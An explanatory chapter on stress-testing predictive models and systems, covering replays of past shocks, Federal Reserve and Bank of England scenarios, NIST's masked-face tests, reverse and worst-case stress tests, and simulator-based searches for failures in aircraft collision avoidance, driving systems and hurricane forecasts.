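A *stress scenario* is a specified severe change in conditions, used to test a system before such a change happens. To test how its stock model would perform in the next pandemic, the grocery shop needs orders and stock levels that don't exist yet. It can use data from a past shock, ask experts to estimate the figures, or alter ordinary records until they resemble a crisis.

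### Replaying an old shock

A *replay* is a backtest that takes a model through a past shock using only what people knew at the time. To replay the spring of 2020, the shop would go through these steps:

1. Choose a date before the shock, such as 29 February 2020, and train the model only on earlier orders.
2. Give the model the later orders one by one, in the sequence in which they arrived.
3. Reveal each outcome only when the shop would have learned it, and retrain on the shop's usual schedule.
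4. Record the errors day by day until conditions settle.
5. Repeat the whole exercise for a quiet period of the same length.

Models lose some accuracy even in ordinary times, so testing them on a quiet period gives a baseline for judging the effect of a shock. Lee's trial run on orders from 2018 and 2019 provided this baseline, which made the collapse after July 2020 much easier to interpret.

The main advantage of replaying a past shock is that testers don't have to guess which things change together. The records already contain the panic buying, late deliveries and sick workers in their real proportions.

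However, information from after the starting date can leak into the test. Suppose one input is each product's average availability during the calendar year. If pasta was in stock 95% of the time in January and February and 40% in the other ten months, its average is 49%. On 1 March, this figure contains strong evidence of a shortage that has barely begun. To prevent such leaks, testers have to calculate every input from records that existed at the time. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* for a model that predicts trip durations. They calculated its inputs, which described traffic in the previous hour, only from trips that had already ended.

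Leest and colleagues' loan data contained only loans that had already ended. A recent loan was therefore included only if it had ended early, so the newest loans were an unrepresentative sample. They limited this bias by using only the first two years of the test period.

Official statistics can leak later information too, because agencies revise them. The American bank stress test of February 2020 used data available on 18 January, when some figures for the end of 2019 were still projections. A replay with today's revised figures would give a model better data than anyone had then.

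The hardest leak to prevent comes from what developers already know about past shocks. A team that remembers 2020 may choose inputs or settings that happen to work for that year, even if the model never trains on 2020 data. Large pretrained models may well have trained on that data.

Even a replay without leaks covers only one shock. A model that would fail in half of all major shocks would still pass one replay half the time, and replays of three different shocks one time in eight. Few companies have usable records of three such shocks. A million orders from the spring of 2020 still cover only one. If the shop repeatedly replays 2020 and keeps whichever version of its model does best, it is also fitting the model to 2020.

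### Turning a story into numbers

Experts can describe shocks that aren't in anyone's records. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, does this for its stress tests, which check whether large banks could keep lending in a severe recession.

The Federal Reserve's *2020 Supervisory Scenarios for Annual Stress Tests Required under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2020) contains a story about a severe global recession with particular trouble in commercial property and company debt. The Fed turned this story into quarterly values for 28 variables, from the start of 2020 to the start of 2023. Sixteen of them describe the American economy. The other twelve give growth, inflation and the dollar's exchange rate for four other economies or regions. A few of the American paths look like this:

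| Quarter | Unemployment | Inflation | Share index | House price index | Government 10-year interest rate | Company 10-year interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 4.5% | 1.7% | 22,262 | 205 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Q2 2020 | 6.1% | 1.1% | 18,623 | 198 | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Q4 2020 | 8.4% | 1.1% | 16,518 | 182 | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Q3 2021 | 10.0% | 1.5% | 19,440 | 158 | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Q1 2023 | 8.5% | 1.7% | 31,454 | 161 | 2.2% | 3.7% |

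The story keeps these numbers consistent with one another. Nervous investors prefer government debt, so the government can borrow cheaply while companies pay far more. A tester who stressed each variable separately might raise interest rates for both the government and companies, which would describe a different crisis.

A written policy guides how high unemployment peaks in the scenario. It calls for a larger rise when the economy starts out stronger. With unemployment starting at about 3.5%, this led to a peak of 10%, roughly the level that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

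Some parts of the scenario are sudden. Banks with large trading businesses must also apply a separate market shock and count all its losses in the first quarter, because markets can break down quickly. Some banks must assume that the trading partner whose failure would cost them most defaults without warning. The Fed can base a market shock on one past episode, several episodes, an invented event or a mixture of these, so a scenario can combine past shocks with expert judgement.

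The Fed and the banks then use models to estimate how the paths would affect each bank's income, loan losses and capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). A lender could test an AI model in a similar way, but it would first have to translate the paths into data about individual applicants, because its model probably takes an applicant's income and debts as inputs, not the national unemployment rate. The lender would have to decide how many applicants would lose their jobs and how often an applicant with a given income and job would fail to repay in the scenario.

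### The scenario and the real spring of 2020

The Fed published its scenario in February 2020, when unemployment was 3.5%. By April, unemployment had risen to 14.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020).

The scenario uses quarterly averages, so comparing it with the April figure exaggerates the difference a little. A later Federal Reserve (2020) chart shows average unemployment of about 13% for the second quarter, more than twice the scenario's 6.1% for that quarter and three points above the scenario's peak.

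The scenario was even further off on how fast unemployment would rise. Its largest quarterly rise was 1.6 percentage points, and unemployment reached 10% only in the third quarter of 2021. Actual unemployment rose by 11.2 points in two months. A lender that checked its model every quarter might have kept up with the scenario's job losses, which were closer to gradual drift, but not with those of April 2020.

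The scenario was severe enough in some respects. It assumed that share prices would fall by 50% by the end of 2020 and that the gap between company and government interest rates would widen to 5.5 percentage points. By June, actual share prices had recovered somewhat and the actual gap was about 3 points. The Fed also never presented the scenario as a forecast.

By mid-March the Fed could see that worse outcomes than those in its scenario were plausible, at least for jobs and output. In early April it wrote three more scenarios, and in June it published the results in *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020). Each scenario is named after the shape of its recession. In the V, the economy starts to recover quickly, in the U, it stays weak for several quarters, and in the W, a second outbreak causes another recession. The table includes loan losses from the Federal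 Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*. The capital ratio is the banks' core capital as a percentage of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. It was 12.0% at the end of 2019.

| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Fall in output | Loans lost over nine quarters | Lowest capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in February | 10.0% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| V | 19.5% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
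| U | 15.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| W | 16.0% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 7.7% |

The V-shaped scenario has the highest peak unemployment of the three new scenarios but the smallest losses, probably because many people soon find work again. A tester who made a scenario harsher only by raising its peak would miss the damage that a long shock does.

The Fed wrote these scenarios after the pandemic had begun, so they aren't evidence that experts can foresee one. Actual unemployment was lower than in any of the scenarios. It fell to 13.3% in May, and forecasters later expected an average of about 9% for the third quarter.

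The Fed had less confidence than usual in its loss estimates. It warned that the relationship between the economy and loan losses could be unusual, partly because of extraordinary government actions. Such a change would be concept shift, which a path for unemployment can't represent. The Fed did add some details specific to a pandemic, such as 80% of hotel rooms being empty.

### Britain's plans for AI stress tests

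In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, and it criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach.

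By March the Bank was planning to work through an AI shock that destroys jobs and businesses, and would consider adding it to its tests of banks, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026). The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the phrase "wait and see" but agreed that stress tests are useful. Breeden described three kinds of work:

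- scenarios for how investment in AI and its adoption could affect the economy and markets
- AI scenarios for tests of cyber defences and of firms' ability to keep services running
- simulations, with authorities abroad, of when AI trading agents might all buy or sell together.

The Bank of England's 2027 cyber and operational resilience stress test will include a scenario with the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which financial authorities practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. According to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the concern is that more sophisticated AI agents and freely available models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat.

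AI may also be the subject of the Bank's next system-wide exercise, which covers banks, investors and markets together. The Bank had not decided in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

The 2027 test covers disrupted services and how quickly firms restore them. A bank could do well on it even if its lending model would fail as soon as borrowers changed their behaviour. The simulations of trading agents are closer to what the committee asked for because they address how automated systems react to one another, as in the Flash Crash, but they are research rather than a test that firms must take.

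### Drawing masks on old photographs

Testers can also create new conditions by altering data they already have. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) digitally added masks to existing photographs of faces and tested face recognition software on them.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, used 6.2 million photographs of a million people. They paired unmasked photographs from applications for immigration benefits with photographs from border crossings, and used software to draw masks on the border photographs. They ran 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic, each set to accept at most one impostor in 100,000, and counted how often each failed to recognise that both photographs showed the same person.

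| Algorithms | Failures without a mask | Failures with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.3% | About 5% |
| Some others that did well without masks | Under 1% | 20% to 50% |

The best algorithms would reject three of 1,000 genuine travellers if none wore masks and about 50 if all did. Some algorithms that were nearly as accurate without masks would reject hundreds with them. Testing on unmasked faces gave little indication of which algorithms would stay accurate when people wore masks.

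NIST drew nine variants of the mask to see which features mattered. For the median algorithm, failures rose about tenfold when the mask left the nose uncovered, and 36-fold when it reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many failures as round ones. In most cases false acceptances fell slightly, so the masks inconvenienced users without letting more impostors through.

Ngan and colleagues list several differences between digital and real masks. The software fitted each mask to the face and gave it a single colour, while real masks fit badly and have patterns. A real dark mask can also make a camera overexpose the skin around the eyes, and drawing a mask on a finished photograph will not reproduce this effect.

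NIST could have run this test before 2020. It had used the photographs in a benchmark since 2018, and people already wore masks in hospitals and against air pollution.

Later in 2020 NIST tested 65 newer algorithms on the same pictures. The best had error rates of 2.4% to 5% on masked faces, and some developers had cut their errors by up to a factor of ten, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*. A warning in 2018 might have led to some of this progress sooner, though developers would have had less reason to act on it. The second round also included pairs in which both faces were masked, which made false acceptances 10 to 100 times as common for most algorithms. The first round had masked only one face in each pair, so it couldn't have revealed this security problem.

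### Why a scenario has to say what changed

A mask doesn't change who the traveller is, but for many other changes, testers can't tell from the inputs alone whether the outcomes change too.

Suppose a music service has 1,000 subscribers and uses a model to predict who will cancel. Of the 900 who listen regularly, 5% cancel. Of the 100 who have stopped listening, 60% cancel. The model predicts that all the inactive subscribers will cancel and all the others will stay, which is right for 91.5% of the 1,000. One week, the records show 500 inactive subscribers instead of 100.

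Perhaps 400 of the 500 subscribers really have stopped listening, and 60% of all 500 will cancel. Or perhaps those 400 still listen as much as before, but the *join*, the step that matches subscribers to their listening records, has failed for them and the system has filled the gaps with zeros.

| | People stopped listening | The join failed |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers recorded as inactive | 500 | 500 |
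| Total who cancel | 325 | 105 |
| Cancellations among those recorded as inactive | 300 | 80 |
| Model's accuracy | 77.5% | 55.5% |

The records look the same in both cases, but the company should try to win back the lost listeners in one and repair its software in the other.

Leest and colleagues tried this with real data from a music service. They lowered activity either by including more low-activity users or by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero. They compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without knowing who had cancelled. *Importance weighting* reweights the old data to match the new, as the shop did to simulate a surge in herb orders, and assumes that users with the same recorded activity still cancel at the same rate. *Optimal transport* changes the activity recorded for the old users and keeps their outcomes, so it assumes that only the records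 have changed.

The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model identifies the people who cancel.

| Method | Users became less active | The join failed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause but was worse than doing nothing for the other. When both causes were present, both methods were worse than doing nothing.

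Leest and colleagues used the software's logs to recreate faults in old data with known outcomes. If the logs show that a join failed for half the users, for example, testers can cause the same failure in the old data. They can then use importance weighting to account for changes in the mix of users, relying only on inputs that the fault didn't affect. In experiments on several datasets, separating the effects of faults from those of changes in the mix of users generally gave better estimates. Most of these experiments assumed that engineers had already found every fault, which is often the hardest step.

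A stress scenario has the same ambiguity. "Recorded pasta sales fall to zero" could mean that customers have left, that the shelves are empty, or that the tills have stopped sending data. The model should predict "missing" only if the shelves are empty.

### A pandemic scenario for the grocery shop

The shop can start from a story in which, on a Monday, the government tells people to stay at home. Customers stock up on food that keeps, the pasta supplier can't meet demand, and many of the shop's workers fall ill. The tills keep working, so sales records stay accurate, but workers report missing items late. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

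| | Before | Day 3 | Week 3 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, compared with normal | 100% | 250% | 150% | 100% |
| Pasta's share of orders | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Pasta in stock | 95% | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| Herbs in stock | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Time from order to collection | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Delay in workers' reports | None | 2 days | 2 days | None |
| Limit on pasta | None | None | 1 packet each | None |

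Testers could turn the table into test data by taking orders from an ordinary month and repeating some of them until the number and mix match each day of the scenario. They then change the outcomes to match the scenario's stock levels. For example, to lower pasta's availability from 95% to 30%, they mark about two thirds of the pasta that was in stock as missing. They should start with the latest orders each day, because pasta is still available before the shop sells out.

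Finally, the testers recalculate every input that depends on the shelves, such as the time since an item last sold. Otherwise, the data would show pasta selling all afternoon from an empty shelf. Because of the one-packet limit, they also need to decide before the test whether "in stock" counts as correct when a customer orders three packets and gets one.

The result depends on whether the variables change together. The shop's simple model always predicts "in stock" and is normally right for 90% of orders. If only the mix of orders changed, its accuracy would rise to 92.5%, because pasta is usually easy to find. If only pasta's availability changed, accuracy would fall to 38%. With both changes it falls to 34%, so the shift towards pasta, which raises accuracy in normal times, lowers it in a shortage. Because the model always predicts "in stock", 34% accuracy also means that workers find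 only 34% of items, a harsher shock than Instacart's low point of 61% in 2020.

Testers should vary a shock's speed separately from its size, because a shop that retrains its model weekly can't respond to a drop that happens over three days but might keep up with a slower one.

How long a shock lasts matters most for the decision to retrain. Suppose the shop retrains its model two weeks into the shortage, using the latest week of reports. The new model predicts "missing" for pasta. If the shortage continues, as in the table, retraining raises accuracy from 34% to 70%. But if the shelves are full again the next day and customers go back to their usual orders, the new model is right for 18% of orders, compared with 90% for the old one. The shop should test both cases, and also one in which the shortage ends and then returns a month later.

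## How can a computer search for the change that breaks a system?

The shop's pandemic scenario tests only the kind of shock its designers thought of. In a *reverse stress test*, testers first decide what counts as a failure, then look for changes that would cause it.

Suppose the shop's stock model always predicts "in stock", and the shop considers it to have failed if its accuracy drops to 50%, which happens when half of the ordered items are missing.

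| Change | When accuracy reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Only pasta runs short | Pasta is in stock 45% of the time |
| Only herbs run short | Never, because accuracy is still 76% with no herbs at all |
| Herbs rise to half of orders, then run short | Herbs are in stock 5% of the time |
| Pasta and herbs run short together | Each is in stock 50% of the time |

The mill fire left pasta in stock 40% of the time. From the first row, the shop could have seen that a shortage this severe would cause the failure, without anyone having to imagine a fire. The second row shows that a herb shortage alone can't cause it.

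With two products, the shop can do these sums by hand. A model with hundreds of inputs can fail in far more ways, so testers need a computer to search for them. They also need a rule for deciding which changes are plausible enough to matter, because almost any system fails under some change.

### Bank supervisors after 2008

Reverse stress tests became part of bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), the international Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told banks to start from an outcome such as insolvency and ask which events could lead to it. For example, a bank with large holdings of complex mortgage-backed products could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, and then whether its protection against losses would still work in those conditions.

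Before the crisis, banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. When risk managers proposed harsher scenarios, senior managers often thought these were implausible. Most also saw little value in reverse stress tests, because the failures seemed so unlikely.

According to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, Britain's bank supervisor at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), thought managers might also have neglected severe events because they expected public authorities to step in. The FSA later required reverse stress tests and gave firms 12 months to introduce them. Hamilton (2010) explains that it counted a firm as failed once the market lost confidence in it, which could happen well before the firm ran out of the capital that regulators require. An AI system can also fail before it reaches the threshold its testers chose. The shop's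 customers might leave when accuracy falls to 70%, in which case a test that searches for changes that lower it to 50% would set the failure threshold too low.

Starting from a failure makes it harder to choose a mild scenario. But managers still judge whether the resulting scenario is plausible, and they can dismiss it, as they dismissed severe scenarios before 2008.

### The worst case within a fixed distance

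*Worst-case evaluation* replaces this judgement with a number. The computer considers every distribution Q within a chosen distance r of the present distribution, P, and finds the one that gives the model the highest average loss. The loss, L, is the penalty for each case. If L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the average loss is the error rate.

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, proposed this as a way to measure how much a bank could lose if its model of the market is wrong. One of the distances they consider is the *Kullback–Leibler distance*, also called relative entropy:

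D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)]

For each situation, Q/P is how many times more common that situation is under Q than under P. The distance is the average logarithm of this ratio over the situations in Q. It is zero if nothing has changed.

Checking every possible Q would take forever, but there is a shortcut, which Breuer and Csiszár credit to earlier work by Ahmadi-Javid. The highest average loss within distance r is

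min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)] }

E_P means the average over the present data, so testers need no data from the new conditions. The formula works because, for any Q and any positive λ, the average loss under Q is at most λD(Q‖P) + λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)]. Since D(Q‖P) is at most r, every λ gives an upper limit on the average loss, and the lowest of these limits is the worst-case average loss. The worst distribution scales each case's weight in proportion to exp(L/λ), so the cases with the largest losses become more common.

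Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and r is 0.14. The formula reaches its minimum at λ ≈ 0.64, where exp(1/λ) is 4.75. The average of exp(L/λ) is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4.75, or about 1.19. The first term of the formula is 0.64 × 0.14 ≈ 0.09 and the second is 0.64 × log 1.19 ≈ 0.11. They add up to 0.20, so the error rate can rise to 20%. A direct calculation confirms this. For the error rate to rise from 5% to 20%, errors have to become four times as common and correct predictions 0.84 times as common, which gives 0.2 log 4 + 0.8 log 0.84 ≈ 0.14, the value of r.

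| Distance r | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.14 | 20% |
| 0.83 | 50% |
| 3.00 | 100% |

The tester still has to choose r, and Breuer and Csiszár say only that it should be larger when the model is more uncertain. One option is to measure past shocks. In the grocery shop, the run on herbs has a distance of 0.22 and the mill fire 0.92. The shop's model is normally wrong 10% of the time, and the formula gives worst-case error rates of 35% and 66% at these distances. The real error rates were 17.5% after the run on herbs and 54% after the fire. The worst case is thus an upper limit on the harm from a shock of a given size, and the actual harm can be lower.

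When a model's answers are scored only as right or wrong, this limit depends only on r and the current error rate. Two models that are both wrong 5% of the time therefore have the same worst case, even if one makes all its mistakes on Saturday evenings and the other makes them at random. The search shows only that performance gets worse when errors become more common. To learn which conditions are most harmful, testers have to restrict what may change or score mistakes by how bad they are.

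### Events that have never happened

Suppose the shop wants the search to include a shock in which a rare kind of order rises to 10% of all orders. If this kind now makes up 1% of orders, r must be at least 0.14. If it makes up one in a million, r must be at least 1.06. If its present probability is zero, as with rationed pasta in the shop's old records, the distance is infinite, so no finite r is large enough.

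Breuer and Csiszár discuss this objection and don't regard it as a serious obstacle in practice. They suggest adding distributions whose average losses are similar to those of the distributions already included. That works for small technical differences, such as replacing a smooth distribution with a list of separate values, but not for rationing, because old records don't show how large the model's losses on rationed packets would be.

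The *Wasserstein distance* avoids this problem by moving cases instead of reweighting them. It is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example, with classes at −1 and +1 and a boundary at 0, the model makes no errors, so reweighting can't produce any, and the worst-case error rate is 0% for every Kullback–Leibler distance r. With Wasserstein distance, the search can move a tenth of the cases just over the boundary. Each moves by about 1, so the average move is about 0.1, and the error rate rises to 10%. At a distance of 1, the error rate can reach 100%.

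However, a computer can produce cases that could not occur in reality. It might change how long ago an item last sold without changing the number of sales, or give a patient the heart rate of a newborn and the age of a pensioner. Testers also have to decide how to add up changes in different inputs, such as whether an extra hour without a sale counts as much as a delivery that comes a day late. If they count a large change as a small one, the search will exploit that, because it looks for the smallest measured change that causes errors.

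The worst case may also be too uniform to be realistic. In one method from *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance* (2018), the worst distribution approaches one where all outcomes are equally likely when its constraint is tightest. The paper therefore lets users supply a more realistic distribution for it to approach, so the method again depends on human judgement.

### Letting only some things change

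*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method that lets testers specify what may change and what must stay the same. Its example is a model that diagnoses sepsis from 17 facts about a patient, including vital signs and laboratory tests. Hospitals differ in how often doctors order a test, and a model that relies on the test may do badly where doctors use it differently. If the search can change everything, it may find a hospital full of unusually old patients instead, and testers won't learn how differences in test ordering affect the model.

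Their method divides the variables into three groups:

- those whose distribution stays fixed, here the patients' demographics and whether they have sepsis
- those that may change, here whether doctors order the test
- everything else, which keeps its old relationship to the first two groups.

The computer then searches the existing data for the subset, of a chosen size, on which the model does worst. Suppose 100 patients have the same age and sex, none has sepsis, and doctors tested 11 of them. If the model makes more mistakes on tested patients, the worst half contains all 11 of them and 39 of the others. In that half, the testing rate has doubled to 22%, while the patients' ages and illnesses are the same. A smaller subset allows a more extreme shift.

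The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 patients held back for the evaluation. Doctors there ordered tests for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. When the search kept the worst 39% of the first hospital's patients, their testing rate reached 23%, and the model was about as accurate on them as it actually was at the second hospital. The method had estimated the effect of a real change, and the only data it used from the second hospital was the testing rate.

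This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison. Subbaswamy and colleagues used the second hospital's known testing rate to decide which estimate to compare, and nobody has that number before a sudden shift. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

In the worst cases the search found, doctors' decisions to test had little to do with whether a patient had sepsis, so the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. But even doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and the model stayed better than qSOFA, a simple score hospitals already use, on all the groups the search selected. A second model, trained to withstand changes in testing, held up better under the most extreme shifts.

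Subbaswamy and colleagues leave the judgement of plausibility to the tester, who chooses what may change and by how much. Their search uses data from real patients instead of a simulator, so it can't invent an impossible patient, but it also can't find new situations. They warn that emergency-department data can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events happen that never occur in an emergency department. They suggest Wasserstein distances as a possible extension, but note that these are hard to compute and often work only for certain kinds of loss. The estimates also become much less certain as the group of patients shrinks, and they may be too optimistic when the worst cases are rare.

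### Learning which series are hard to forecast

Testers can also look for warning signs in a forecasting model's past failures. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) used 49,794 monthly series from three forecasting competitions. They trained a forecasting model on each competition's series and measured its errors on 12 months held out of training. Then they trained a second model to predict which series would be in the tenth with the largest errors, using up to 42 features of each series' history, such as how closely it follows a straight line.

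The second model had few examples of large errors to learn from, so the researchers generated more by blending the features of known hard series. If one series has a trend strength of 0.2 and a seasonal strength of 0.8, and another has 0.4 and 0.6, a blend halfway between them has 0.3 and 0.7. With the better of two blending methods, the second model's AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on the first collection, from 0.57 to 0.71 on the second, and from 0.73 to 0.79 on the third. A company could use such a model to decide when to ignore a forecast.

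Each artificial example is a row of features, not a series, so nobody can run the forecasting model on it to confirm that it is hard. There may not be any series with those features. Blending also produces only mixtures of difficulties that have already occurred. The method is better at finding forecasts that are always difficult than ones that will fail because of a sudden shift, since a series can have a calm, regular history until the month a rival opens next door.

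### The most probable way to fail

If testers know how likely different shocks are, they can look for the most probable failure. Suppose a system fails when two independent shocks, each measured in standard deviations, add up to 6. If both follow the normal distribution, two shocks of 3 are about 8,000 times as likely as a shock of 6 in one and 0 in the other. A tester who tried only single shocks would miss the most probable failure.

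*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) builds on this idea for financial systems. When a very large loss occurs, the shocks behind it are almost always close to the most probable combination that could have caused it. Deo defines a plausible scenario as one near that combination, so the model of the shocks determines what is plausible and nobody has to pick a scenario by hand.

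Deo also describes a way to make past shocks more extreme. It multiplies the largest shock by a chosen factor s and each smaller one by s to the power of log(1 + its size) / log(1 + the largest size). For example, if s is 4 and two past losses were 99 and 9, the larger becomes 99 × 4 = 396. For the smaller, the power is log 10 / log 100, or one half, so it becomes 9 × 2 = 18. In tests on two simulated financial networks, the method reproduced the pattern of large losses, even in settings where other generators produced no scenario severe enough.

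However, the answer can depend on the choice of probability model. If the two shocks follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, one shock of 6 is about 2.7 times as likely as two of 3. Testers have little data on extreme events to help them judge which distribution is right. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drew a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, when the statistical relationships behind such probabilities tended to break down under stress.

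### A search for near-collisions between aircraft

A failure can depend on a series of events over time rather than a single shock. *Adaptive stress testing* uses a simulator to search for the most probable series that leads to a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, including Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University, applied the method to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was then a prototype and has since become the standard meant to replace the older TCAS.

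The team defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At every step, the simulator draws random disturbances x, such as a pilot's decision to turn, with a probability that depends on the current state s. The search looks for the disturbances that maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on condition that the flight ends in a failure. It does this by *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program tries actions and learns which of them earn the highest score. A flight earns a large bonus if it ends in a near-collision. Otherwise, it loses points for how far apart the aircraft stayed at their closest, so the program can tell when it is getting warmer. Each disturbance also adds the logarithm of its probability, which is a negative number and lower for rarer events. Suppose one route to failure needs four events with a probability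 of 10% each, and another needs one event at 0.1% and three at 90%. The first has a probability of 0.01% and the second of 0.07%, so the program prefers the second, despite its one very rare event.

The researchers received ACAS X as a finished program and couldn't see its internal state, so they let the search choose *seeds*, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, which meant the search could return to any promising moment and try different continuations. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes this as a way to avoid controlling every part of a complicated simulator directly. Using seeds also lets testers examine software whose developers won't reveal how it works. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships.

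The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. These numbers are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting situations that were likely to end in a near-collision and the search then steered the pilots towards one.

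One clearly useful finding was that, in some encounters between three aircraft, ACAS X told all of them to climb or descend at the same rate, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

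Other failures were less convincing. In some, two aircraft were about to pass at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee and colleagues explain that this is even less likely than their model assumes, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it gives any instruction, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. In another case, Lee and colleagues weren't sure that the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. The model of pilots' behaviour came from a large amount of radar data, but people who knew the system still had to check what the search had found.

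They also had to decide which failures to fix. ACAS X could have prevented some of them by intervening earlier, but it would then have given pilots more unnecessary alerts.

Lee and colleagues also looked for cases where one system failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best-scoring flights from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these flights, from 10 starting situations. When they searched for the opposite case, TCAS alone failed in 39 flights, from 22 situations. ACAS X was safer overall, and in large random simulations it reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. But a company replacing an old system may want to know about the few cases where the new one is worse, which average results don't show.

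A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a system is safe. For the 82 two-aircraft situations in which the search found no near-collision, the researchers couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### When the fault is in the simulator

A search counts any failure as a success, including one that happens only because the simulator is wrong. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, measured how often this might happen with three AI systems that keep a car in its lane. They searched for roads on which the car would leave its lane, and counted a failure as valid if it happened in all three of their driving simulators. A failure on one 70-metre road with three bends did not qualify, because the system left its lane in only two of the three simulators.

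When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures it found were valid on average. Running every road in two simulators during the search and favouring roads on which the results agreed raised the share to 70%. Searching in each simulator separately and combining the results afterwards gave 65%.

Simulators that agree with each other may still not match a road test, because all three may leave out the same thing, such as worn lane markings. A failure that occurs in only one may be real if that simulator is the most accurate, but a failure that another simulator doesn't reproduce is a poor reason to redesign a car.

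Running several simulators takes more computing, so newer methods try to use the detailed ones only when needed. *SimFusion* (2026) learns to predict when a fast, simple simulator will give the same result as a slow, detailed one, and uses the fast one in those cases. It found substantially more failures than a search that always used the same simulator. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a neural network to predict how a drive would continue, ranks situations by how likely they are to end in failure, and runs the highest-ranked ones in the simulator. The network sometimes predicts that the car will drive on past the point where it crashes in the simulator. This matters little as long as dangerous situations still rank above safe ones, because the simulator confirms each failure. But if the network never predicts a certain kind of crash, the situations that lead to it may rank too low to be simulated.

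### Steering a hurricane

A search is faster if it can calculate which changes to try. In a *differentiable* model, software can work out how a tiny change in each starting value would affect the result. The search then makes many small changes, each in the direction that moves the result toward failure fastest. This method is called gradient descent.

Hakim and Agrawal used gradient descent to make their altered hurricanes. They searched for small changes to the weather of 22 September 2022 that would, two days later, bring Hurricane Fiona ashore as a very strong storm at the place where Hurricane Sandy had landed in 2012. Sandy had taken a unique turn to the west and devastated part of the American East Coast, while the real Fiona stayed offshore and went north to Canada. The search adjusted the starting conditions 1,000 times, with a penalty for large changes.

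In the altered forecast, Fiona became a Sandy-like storm. It turned sharply towards the coast, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of cold air in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane. Four other hurricanes also became Sandy-like storms, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa. In an earlier study, Whittaker and Di Luca used the same approach to make a 2021 heatwave 3.7°C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary simulations.

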